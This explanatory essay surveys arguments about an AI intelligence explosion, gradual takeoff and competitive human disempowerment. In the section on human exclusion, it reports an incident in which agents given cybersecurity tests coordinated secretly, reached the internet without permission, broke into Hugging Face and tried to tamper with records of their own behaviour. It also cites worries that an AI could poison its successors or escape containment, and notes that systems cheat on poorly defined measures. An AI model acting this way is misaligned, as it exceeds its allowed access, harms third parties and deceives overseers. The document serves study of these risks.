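The calculation assumes full automation, so it doesn't show that AI systems can achieve it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that they will be able to soon. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he thought AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years away, and that systems at least as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030.

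AI's progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2023, leading models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics these systems do best. Both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and in both a system can check whether an attempt has worked.

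Patel quotes an objection from Ord, who accepts that AI systems are starting to automate proof but sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Proof is only part of what mathematicians do, since someone had to invent group theory before anyone could prove theorems about groups.

Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and they value a new way of thinking much more than a long list of solved conjectures. AI companies mainly want models that train more efficiently or perform better, and they will use a method that nobody understands. His example is the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, published in 2017. According to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, people could have invented it two years earlier.

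The reply to Ord is good, because many small, well-defined improvements could add up to rapid progress in AI. The transformer example is weaker, because it is much easier to see which existing ideas belonged together once somebody has combined them. Checking a new training method can also take far more computation than checking a formal proof, since a company may have to use a data centre for months to find out whether the method works at full scale.

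*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses a related problem raised by a critic, Cindy Wu. Somebody has to define a measure before a system can improve its score on it, and systems can cheat on a poorly defined one. Wu thinks that turning vague goals into measures that systems can't game is most of the work of building general AI. Patel answers that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it didn't see in training, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it can solve.

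He adds that improvements found on one measure often carry over to other tasks. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also proved good at generating images. Developers first built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple programming problems, and these models are now useful in many other areas.

Wu also argued that Patel was too quick to assume that AI could produce the necessary data. Patel responded by describing a study he had funded with a Princeton student, Jerry Han. They compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and better machine-generated text. AI researchers do this work without being experts in other subjects, so Patel expects automated researchers to be able to do it too.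 The finding supports him for pre-training, but it doesn't show how a system would get reliable feedback in fields such as biology, where tests are slow and expensive.

Patel thinks the loop can start before AI is good at everything. He notes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editing. He expects systems with a narrow talent for AI research to make as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. The more general abilities would come at the end of that year.

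### Slower loops through chips

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adds two loops. In one, AI improves chips by doing the research at companies that design chips and chip-making machines. In the other, AI and robots make more chips by doing all the work of production, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories. The table gives the paper's rough estimates for each loop on its own. "Room to grow" is how far the loop could raise effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, before reaching physical limits.

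| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new system | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip design | Many months to make enough of the new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold |

The software loop has the shortest delays, and AI will probably take over its work first, so an explosion that began with software would be the most sudden. The two slower loops, chip technology and chip production, are more likely to accelerate. In the past, each doubling of spending on chip research produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. The argument for chip production is simpler. If robots can build robots and factories, twice as many robots can build twice as many of both. With all three loops running, Davidson and colleagues put the chance of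 acceleration at about 90%, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

The estimate of how much software could improve has two parts. Training the first human-level AI system might take about 10²⁹ calculations, while a person's learning takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴, so matching human efficiency would be a hundred-thousandfold gain. Davidson and colleagues guess that a further ten-millionfold gain might be possible beyond that, with very wide uncertainty. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced an improvement about as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Together, the two gains would be a trillionfold increase, equal to four such steps if the relationship held. By comparison, the nine doublings in the 17-month example are a gain of only about 500-fold.

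If the software loop stalls, an explosion could still come later. Davidson and colleagues describe a gradual scenario in which software and chip design aren't enough, and progress continues at about its 2020 to 2024 pace until automated factories speed it up. In another scenario, a software explosion improves effective compute a thousandfold and stalls, and growth resumes slowly through chips. In a third, the software explosion is large enough to shorten manufacturing delays, so the later loops start fast. But they think a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days, which Bostrom took seriously, is now very unlikely, because training takes months and computing power is limited.

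The type of explosion would also affect who could influence it. A software explosion would most likely happen in the United States, and a single company might pull far ahead. An explosion that needed new factories would involve mines, power stations and suppliers in many countries, probably including China and the Gulf states. AI developers would then depend on more people, at least until robots could do those people's work.

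### The story told in *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario about this mechanism is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI the year before and risked losing millions of dollars in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

The scenario describes the intelligence explosion month by month. According to Web Directions' *AI 2027*, a summary of a podcast with the two men, rapidly improving coding agents drive the explosion, which arrives by 2027 during an AI arms race between the United States and China. On the podcast, they also discussed automated copies of a leading AI researcher working on further progress, and groups of AI systems jointly pursuing goals that people didn't intend.

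A scenario like this makes it easier to see how technical and political events might affect each other. For example, a government that fears falling behind has a reason to let the research continue even when its own experts are worried. But detail can make a story seem more likely than it is, even though every added event is one more thing that has to happen. The mechanism could be right even if the dates and most of the plot are wrong.

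Kokotajlo still expects superintelligence in 2027. In late November 2026 he debated Ege Erdil, a more sceptical AI researcher, on Patel's podcast. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave it around a 20% chance, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that even the lower figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

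### From a runaway to human exclusion

A runaway would leave people with less time to secure a place for themselves and less oversight of AI. As AI systems take over the research, people have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. Chan and colleagues worry that a system with bad goals could then "poison" the development of its successors or escape the computers its developers meant to keep it on.

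In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an example of failed containment. The company had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their own behaviour. These agents were doing hacking tests, not designing new AI systems, but an automated laboratory would rely on similar barriers to contain its agents.

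Rapid progress would also weaken some of society's defences more than others. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. Political checks are vulnerable too, because they work only while no state, company or branch of government can vastly outthink the others. Some of these dangers might arrive slowly. AI could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it was superhuman at everything, and experiments in the physical world would still take time.

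Chan and colleagues want governments to act before an intelligence explosion starts, because normal lawmaking would be too slow once it was under way. They propose that AI companies report how much of their research AI does and how fast their systems are improving, and that governments consider placing independent auditors inside the companies. They also want governments to develop ways to slow the process down, and suggest limits on how fast AI capabilities can grow, isolated networks for automated research, ways to shut down dangerous experiments, and ways to check that other countries are keeping to any agreement. They call for emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control, and for giving citizens AI tools to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI by the state. They acknowledge that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing down every company except one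 they favour.

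## The case that progress would stay gradual

Governments would have far more time to prepare if AI progress stayed gradual. People who expect gradual progress reject different parts of the runaway claim. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three predictions that are often made together. The first is that AI will soon automate most AI research and greatly speed it up. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at nearly every mental task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, whereas electricity and the internet took decades.

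Naam disputes the strength of the feedback loop behind the first prediction, and *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) predicts that friction will keep the loop from running away. But a reader could accept the first prediction and still doubt the third.

### Many small innovations

The oldest gradualist argument is about whether one AI project could pull away from everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a series of 2008 blog posts on whether an AI system could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It keeps the main improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

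The closest real example Hanson knew was the work of the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the tools don't seem to have made his team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights aren't enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

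He has since applied the same reasoning to AI. He sees intelligence as skill at many mental tasks, with no single place to improve it. Industry likewise took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, though somebody in the year 1000 who heard it was coming might have imagined a blacksmith making it in his forge and using it to rule the town.

Hanson also said that a leader's advantage grows if early wins provide the resources for later ones, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if competitors learn about each other's work, share standards or buy from one another. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier breakthroughs mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

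Yudkowsky accepted these conditions but added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this helped to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. A better mouse didn't improve the brains of Engelbart's engineers, whereas an AI system that redesigns itself also improves the designer. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky argued that such a loop should either peter out rapidly or "go FOOM", because anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

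Chan and colleagues' growth model partly supports him, since growth is steady only if r is exactly 1. But progress can be gradual without such an exact balance. Suppose λ exceeds β by only 0.05 and the first doubling of software quality takes a year. Each doubling then takes about 97% as long as the one before, and the pace of progress takes almost 15 years to double. Most people would call that acceleration gradual.

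The history of language models fits Hanson's account fairly well. Han's finding about better training data suggests that progress came from many small improvements more than from one great insight. The leading companies are also close together, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's rival proofs suggest. Hanson's account fits less well on generality, because he expected broad ability to require thousands of good modules, but developers now get programming, translation and mathematics from a single network.

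His argument is stronger against one project taking over the world than against an intelligence explosion. The loop that Chan and colleagues describe could run in several companies at once, each a few months behind the next. Hanson also doesn't expect growth to stay slow forever. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition in the next few centuries. The transition would last roughly a decade, and afterward the economy might double every few months or faster, instead of every fifteen years. An economy that doubled every three months would grow sixteenfold in a year. Hanson has worked out one version in detail, an economy of software copies of human brains.

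### Intelligence as a society

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, members of a Google research team, argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) that the idea of one enormous mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong" and that intelligence was social from the start. In their account, every earlier leap in intelligence created a larger social unit instead of a better individual brain. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to rediscover all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy let societies run systems that no single member understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, kept grain accounts without knowing what they did for the economy.

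Their experimental evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Two of the three had studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with other colleagues. They found that the working often resembles a discussion among people with different views who question and correct each other. By strengthening this pattern, they showed that it contributes to the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to reason this way, and reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers was enough to make the pattern more common.

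This is good evidence that argument improves reasoning, but weaker evidence that powerful AI needs many separate minds, because a single network wrote every part of each discussion.

Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. Evans and colleagues want designers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A court works because "judge" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Similarly, an AI system in a labour department could check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and one in the judicial branch could check the systems that the executive uses.

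An explosion of this kind could still be fast and could still exclude people. The millions of AI researchers that one company might run would already be a society. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were a smaller one, and it included no people. Evans and colleagues say that humans remain in the loop, but they also expect most of the minds to be non-biological. People would keep a role only if someone designed the institutions to include them, and a company racing its competitors might not do that.

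### From a finished model to a changed economy

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes another case for gradual change, which would apply however fast the AI companies moved. They consider AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, so they expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They describe several stages, each with its own speed limits. "Invention" is the development of new AI methods, such as language models, and "innovation" is turning those methods into products. Adoption comes later, when people and businesses decide to use a product, and organisations and laws then have to adapt.

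One of their historical examples is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around machines that each had its own motor.

Slow adoption can also hold back the earlier stages. Language models learned from text that was already on the internet, but Narayanan argues in slides for a World Bank conference that AI now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. Early figures in the slides show that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about 25% more done while using it. These figures predate the agents of 2026, but they show that a technology can become popular long before it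 does much of the work.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to recursive self-improvement. They argue that many obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the consequences of failing to modernise it are obvious. They expected the world of 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025". A few weeks before 2027, that seems roughly right for most people's daily lives, but not for mathematics or programming.

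Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that AI could far surpass people at certain tasks, and predicted that it wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. Alexander objected that there was no evolutionary reason for humans to be perfect forecasters. They replied that human ability also depends on tools and training, and that experts with simple software may already be close to the best possible forecasts. In 2026, AI systems matched a team of professionals in a comparison on the forecasting site Metaculus, so the prediction may soon prove wrong.

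Programming is a better test of the main argument, because adoption there has been very fast. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that AI writes nearly all the code at many companies, and that these companies deliver software moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects the same in most office work, with AI doing the tasks people understand well enough to specify and people doing the hard-to-define work between those tasks.

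This precedent is a serious reason not to assume that automating tasks speeds up progress proportionally. But it involves systems that still need people for the work in between, and it would no longer apply if AI learned to do that work too.

Narayanan has become more cautious on this point. The 2025 guide said the argument would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) says it holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. Narayanan still doubts that this would lead to superintelligence, but he thinks a fully closed self-improvement loop could break the balance that leaves people in control, and that regulators should target it.

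AI companies can also adopt AI without waiting for hospitals or courts to change, because they write their own software and run their own experiments. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) similarly says that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life, because companies have to redesign their work and governments have to develop expertise. It also quotes Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AI is advancing faster than existing political, economic and legal institutions can cope with.

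The comparison with electricity has another weakness. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI system could do much of the work of redesigning a factory around itself and teaching the staff to use it, which would shorten the delay. Legal barriers such as medical licensing would remain, because the system couldn't license itself or change the law.

### The slowest step sets the pace

The bottlenecks Thorstad described could also limit the effects of very fast AI outside AI research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with tasks done one after another, and AI takes over the tasks that fill 90 of those days.

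| Speed of AI on its tasks | Days for AI's tasks | Days for the rest | Total days | Speed of whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 45 | 10 | 55 | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 9 | 10 | 19 | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 | 9.2 times |
| Instant | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 times |

Even if AI finishes its part instantly, the rest of the project still takes ten days. Increasing AI's speed from ten times human speed to infinite speed would make the whole project less than twice as fast.

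The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to the whole economy in 2017, and Charles Jones has continued to work on it under the name of "weak links". In such a model, output depends most on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. How much it depends on them is a matter of the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula for total output Y is

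Y = (average of Xᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

Here X is productivity at each task, and every task starts at 1. If productivity becomes infinite at 90% of the tasks and stays at 1 for the rest, then for any σ below 1 output rises by a factor of

10^(σ/(1−σ))

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Largest possible increase in output |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 10,000 times |
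| 1 or more | No limit |

The 100-day project corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Weak links therefore set a low limit only if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, and nobody knows what the elasticity would be in an economy where machines do most of the work.

The maximum speed also rises as AI takes over more tasks. In the project, automating 95 days instead of 90 raises it from ten times to twenty, and automating 99 raises it to a hundred. Each additional day automated raises the maximum by more than the last, so companies have a growing incentive to automate whatever remains. People whose old tasks have been automated can also help with the remaining ones, if the work is easy to divide. The model gives good reason to expect disappointing gains from partial automation, but it doesn't show that automation will stop before it covers every task.

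### A century of technology in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. It describes a "technology explosion" after AI matches human thinking, followed by an "industrial explosion" in physical production. At ten times the historical pace, the progress made in the 66 years between the first powered flight and the first Moon landing would take less than seven years, and a government would face forty years of change in a four-year term.

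Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because scientists need time for experiments, manufacturers need supply chains for specialised materials, and companies must comply with regulations.

A drug might take ten years to develop, with two for laboratory research and eight for trials, approval and production. If AI made the laboratory research instant, the drug would still take eight years. But AI might also pick better candidates, so that fewer fail, and companies could test ten times as many drugs at once. After the first eight years, ten times as many new drugs could arrive each year, though each would still take eight years to develop.

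Progress can be much faster despite long delays when projects run side by side. Delays matter more when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Running more experiments at once also requires more laboratories, equipment and patients, so a tenfold speed-up in technology generally would need a large expansion of physical capacity as well as cleverer research.

### Robots that build robots

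*The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how that expansion might happen. In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, for example by telling an inexperienced person how to repair a machine. The paper estimates that this could increase physical output about tenfold within a few years. More productive workers would contribute a factor of about two, better-run organisations three, and a larger number of manual workers two. These factors multiply to twelve, though all are very uncertain. People would have plenty of work in this stage but less and less say in what they did.

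In the second stage, robots replace human labour and build more robots and factories. The important measure is then the doubling time, or how long it takes to double the number of robots and other machines that do physical work. The final stage relies on nanotechnology, and the amount of physical labour might eventually double in days.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The tables show how much steel, power and machinery an economy uses to make more steel, power and machinery. If robots supply cheap labour and the economy devotes its output to expansion, these quantities imply a growth rate. For example, if a group of factories can cover its own repairs and materials and still build an equal group each year,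 the number of factories doubles every year.

The article finds that physical output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now. A podcast from the research organisation Forethought reports a similar result even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. It also argues that scarce raw materials aren't an absolute limit and that competition would make it difficult for any country to choose slow growth.

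If robots began by doing only a thousandth of the world's physical work and their output doubled every year, they would need about ten years to match the present total, because ten doublings multiply output about a thousandfold. The tables describe industries that people run today, so they can't show whether robots will be able to do the work. The estimate therefore depends on a separate argument that AI capable of mental work could soon do physical work too.

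Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* goes further and discusses a case for weekly doublings, which could last only a short time. A million tonnes of robots that doubled every week for a year would weigh about three-quarters as much as the Earth. Long before that, they would run out of accessible materials, energy, or ways to get rid of their waste heat.

The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber also thinks the real leap will come from machines that build machines. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026), he describes a "civilization of machines" whose members copy and improve themselves once robots can operate the tools that only people can use now. Capable robots would then set off the explosion, rather than result from a software explosion as in the usual account.

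### The gap between digital and physical work

The results of 2026 are consistent with rapid digital progress and slower physical progress. OpenAI's agents could work on the Millennium Prize problem entirely on computers, and software could check the proof, so they did not have to wait for deliveries or physical experiments.

Biological research is harder to speed up in this way. An AI system can propose a molecule or an explanation for a disease in minutes, but a laboratory then has to make the molecule or test the explanation in living cells. Better models can reduce the number of failed experiments, but the remaining experiments still have to wait for cells to grow.

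The gap is clearest in robotics. Erdil, who doubts that an intelligence explosion will come soon, predicted in Patel's November debate that by next year AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. That would be rapid progress, but it is a modest goal compared with solving a Millennium Prize problem. An economy of robots that build factories would need far more than laundry folding, including reliable repairs in places not designed for robots.

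The gap may not last, because controlling a robot is partly a software problem. If AI researchers improved that software as quickly as they have improved mathematical reasoning, the main delay would be manufacturing enough robots. Until then, a software-driven explosion could change AI research and other computer work within months, while farms, hospitals and building sites changed over years.

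## The case that competition could leave people behind without an explosion

Even if AI took decades to change farms, hospitals and offices, competition could still leave people with no role in them. A company that can do its work more cheaply without people has a reason to do so, and a company that refuses may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Armies and governments compete too. The argument doesn't require machines to improve themselves or anyone to want the result.

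### Butler and Joy

Samuel Butler made an early version of this argument in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He described machines as a new kingdom of life alongside plants and animals. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best, so machines evolve through selection for usefulness, as living things evolve through natural selection. Butler expected this process to make machines the superior race, and people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

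He thought the machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. But this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and he noticed that people had an interest in giving them that ability. The letter is partly satire, and it ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately. Its comparison of people to horses is less comforting now than in 1863, because the number of horses fell sharply once engines could do their work.

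Bill Joy (2000), co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the worry to readers of *Wired* magazine in *Why the future doesn't need us*. He quoted a passage that had troubled him when he read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. It describes people letting machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, though people never hand over power and the machines never seize it. Eventually the decisions become too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

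Joy considered Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. However, the reasoning conflates depending on machines with losing control of them. Turning off the world's electricity grids would also kill many people, but that doesn't mean the grids control us. People who depend on machines lose control only if they also can't judge or change what the machines decide.

Joy found a harsher version in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec. When a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals displaced almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, Moravec argued, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. The comparison is loose because people, unlike marsupials, can pass laws. Moravec accepted this and thought taxes on the robots' output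 might support people very comfortably for a long time.

Joy took these passages to his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, who replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That may be true, but the drift Kaczynski describes also happens through people getting used to each small change.

### What selection could remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) examined where such competition might lead. He argued against the view that evolution, having produced consciousness and civilisation, will go on producing things people value. That record might be luck, he argued, since nobody would be around to notice on planets where evolution had gone badly, and even a reliable trend could end. He described two disastrous scenarios, which he didn't predict but thought nobody had good grounds to dismiss.

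Both scenarios involve emulations, which are working software copies of particular human brains. In the first, the "Mindless Outsourcers", an emulation stops doing arithmetic because it can buy the answers from a specialised program. It then hires another program to put its thoughts into words, and finally one to manage its life. Cheaper competitors displace the emulations that keep these abilities. Standard components gradually replace whole minds, until the economy is extremely complex and nobody in it is conscious. Bostrom thought such a world would in effect be uninhabited, though others dispute whether a world of unfamiliar successors would be worthless.

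He acknowledged that whole minds might be the most efficient arrangement. For example, a language program might work well only with a mathematics program built to match it. But he saw no strong reason to count on this.

In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but do nothing except repetitive work. People enjoy jokes, music, friendship and sport because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but the same tastes may not help in a different environment. People are already poorly adapted for reproducing in the present one. Hardly any men donate to sperm banks as often as they can, for example, even though doing so would give them more children.

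Art and humour might survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail. Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt this. Many animal displays serve to attract mates, which software doesn't need to do. An auditor might inspect a mind directly, so the mind wouldn't need to show off to prove its abilities. And some displays are pure waste, such as rival chiefs publicly destroying property to outdo each other.

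In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala compared the process to a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. The strands no longer had to make a protein coat or infect anything, and the fastest copiers took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units of genetic code to 220. Sotala argued that human nature likewise depends on constraints that technology could remove, such as having separate minds and desires that nobody can edit, and being unable to copy the best workers.

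The experiment shows how much selection can remove once a trait stops being useful. But Spiegelman set up the dishes and decided when to transfer the strands. Under different conditions, different strands would have become most common, so the outcome depends on who sets the conditions and whether anyone can change them.

Bostrom distinguished two ways a less efficient group could lose the competition. It might run out of resources and die out, or it might survive while its share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero. Suppose people who keep time for leisure own 99% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 4% a year. A second group, which only works and reinvests, owns the other 1%, and its wealth grows by 5% a year.

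| Years | Share owned by the workers-only group | Wealth of the leisured group, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 100 | 2.6% | 50 times |
| 300 | 15% | 130,000 times |
| 480 | 50% | 150 million times |
| 700 | 89% | 840 billion times |

The leisured group keeps getting richer while it loses its majority. Its survival is in danger mainly once growth reaches physical limits, because each group can then expand only at the other's expense. Bostrom considered even the peaceful version a disaster, since the other group would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. Laws and tastes could change many times in 480 years, but the argument is much more pressing if the competitors can multiply in days.

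### Wages when workers can copy themselves

A child takes many years to become a useful worker, but a copy of a brain emulation would have all of the original's skills at once. Robin Hanson analysed the economics of such copying in 1994, and Bostrom drew on his work.

Suppose an emulated accountant costs $1,000 a year to run, and employers pay $50,000 a year for the work. Each new copy brings a profit of $49,000, so somebody makes more copies. The extra accountants push the wage down until it reaches about $1,000, when copying is no longer profitable. If every doubling in the number of accountants cut the wage by a fifth, this would take 18 doublings, or about four months at one doubling a week.

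A human accountant competing with copies of a person's mind would have to accept the same wage as the copies, and in most countries couldn't live on it. The copies don't have to be any smarter than the person they came from, so people could lose their livelihoods without an intelligence explosion.

Economic growth wouldn't keep wages up for long. Average income rises only if output grows faster than the population, and if the copies of one emulation doubled every week, they would outnumber the people alive today after 33 weeks. A government that guaranteed each copy an income would soon go bankrupt. Bostrom noted that even if civilisation spread into space at the speed of light, its resources would grow only at a rate proportional to the square of the elapsed time, which exponential copying would eventually overtake.

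Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes this economy at length. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it as an economy that runs too fast for ordinary people to compete in, where most workers are short-lived copies of a few extremely productive individuals.

The economist Thomas Malthus described the same mechanism for human populations, with births instead of copying. History only partly supports it. *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* (2025), a post on a history blog, points out that world population has grown more or less continuously since farming began, although particular regions did show Malthusian pressures. It concludes that the Malthusian long run is so long that it almost doesn't matter. This is a good objection for people, who reproduce slowly, but it is weak for software because software can be copied quickly.

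The wage result has two larger gaps. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and a government could limit copying. The first may not matter much, because AI systems are already easy to copy. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered whether AI workers could bring back Malthusian conditions and make basic necessities unaffordable for people.

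### Competitive traps and the case for a singleton

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) extended the argument from emulations to competition in general, and named the process after an ancient god of child sacrifice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, counts fourteen examples in the essay of people stuck in a situation that is bad for all of them. In one, fishermen don't install filters that would benefit them all, because they can't punish those who profit by going without.

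In another example, rats on an island at first have plenty of food and time to make art. As the island fills up, some rats give up art to spend more time looking for food, and more of their young survive. Eventually no rat makes art, yet the rats are as hungry as before because all their rivals have given it up too.

Alexander thought four things had kept human societies from ending up this way. There are often spare resources. Bodies have limits, so an employer who never lets workers sleep gets less work out of them. Companies and politicians have to please customers, employees and voters. And people can coordinate, for instance through laws. Technology threatens the first three. Copying could use up the spare resources, machines don't need sleep, and a coffee plantation with robot pickers doesn't have to offer wages that attract workers.

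The remaining option is coordination. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, agrees that many of the world's problems come from how people respond to incentives, but argues that progress is possible if people try hard enough. This argument has some merit, since many countries banned child labour even though employers had competitive reasons to use it.

Bostrom thought coordination would have to go much further. He preferred to change incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising whole, conscious minds. Mindless systems that did useful work and threatened nobody could remain. He preferred this to preventing ruthless competitors from ever arising, because some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves, and minds can change as they learn. A society that prevented all such change would stagnate.

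He didn't expect a free market to do this by itself. Powerful competitors might steal from others or buy favourable laws. The values of the leisured population might drift over time. Millions of people might want conscious, playful beings to exist in the far future, but each would know their own contribution made almost no difference, so they would spend the money on something else.

Bostrom thought a single country couldn't solve the problem either. If it taxed its most efficient producers to protect everyone else, it would fall behind countries that didn't, and selection would continue between countries. He concluded that only a "singleton" could control evolution, meaning a single decision-maker at the highest global level that could prevent competition it didn't want. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers,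 or even a moral code that people everywhere enforce.

The argument for a singleton holds only if countries that fall behind economically eventually lose their independence. Today, at least, a country with a slow economy can hold off a richer rival if it has nuclear weapons. Bostrom's definition is also broad enough that a lasting, enforceable treaty among the leading powers might qualify, though making it last would be difficult. Bostrom also acknowledged the danger that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. Sotala doubted that any singleton would work and expected humanity to vanish eventually.

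Alexander hoped for an intelligence explosion because an AI system that shared human values and got far enough ahead of all competitors could end the race to the bottom. A slow takeoff with many competing systems gives people more time, but it isn't safer in every respect because the competition continues.

### Companies that trade only with one another

*Ascended Economy?*, which Alexander wrote in 2016, follows one imaginary company through the process. It makes batteries for electric cars.

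| Stage | Who does the work | Who owns the company | Who buys the batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An inventor, factory workers and a chief executive | People saving for retirement | Parents who drive their children to football |
| 2 | Design software, robots and a management program | People saving for retirement | Parents who drive their children to football |
| 3 | The same machines | An automated investment fund | Companies that truck raw materials |
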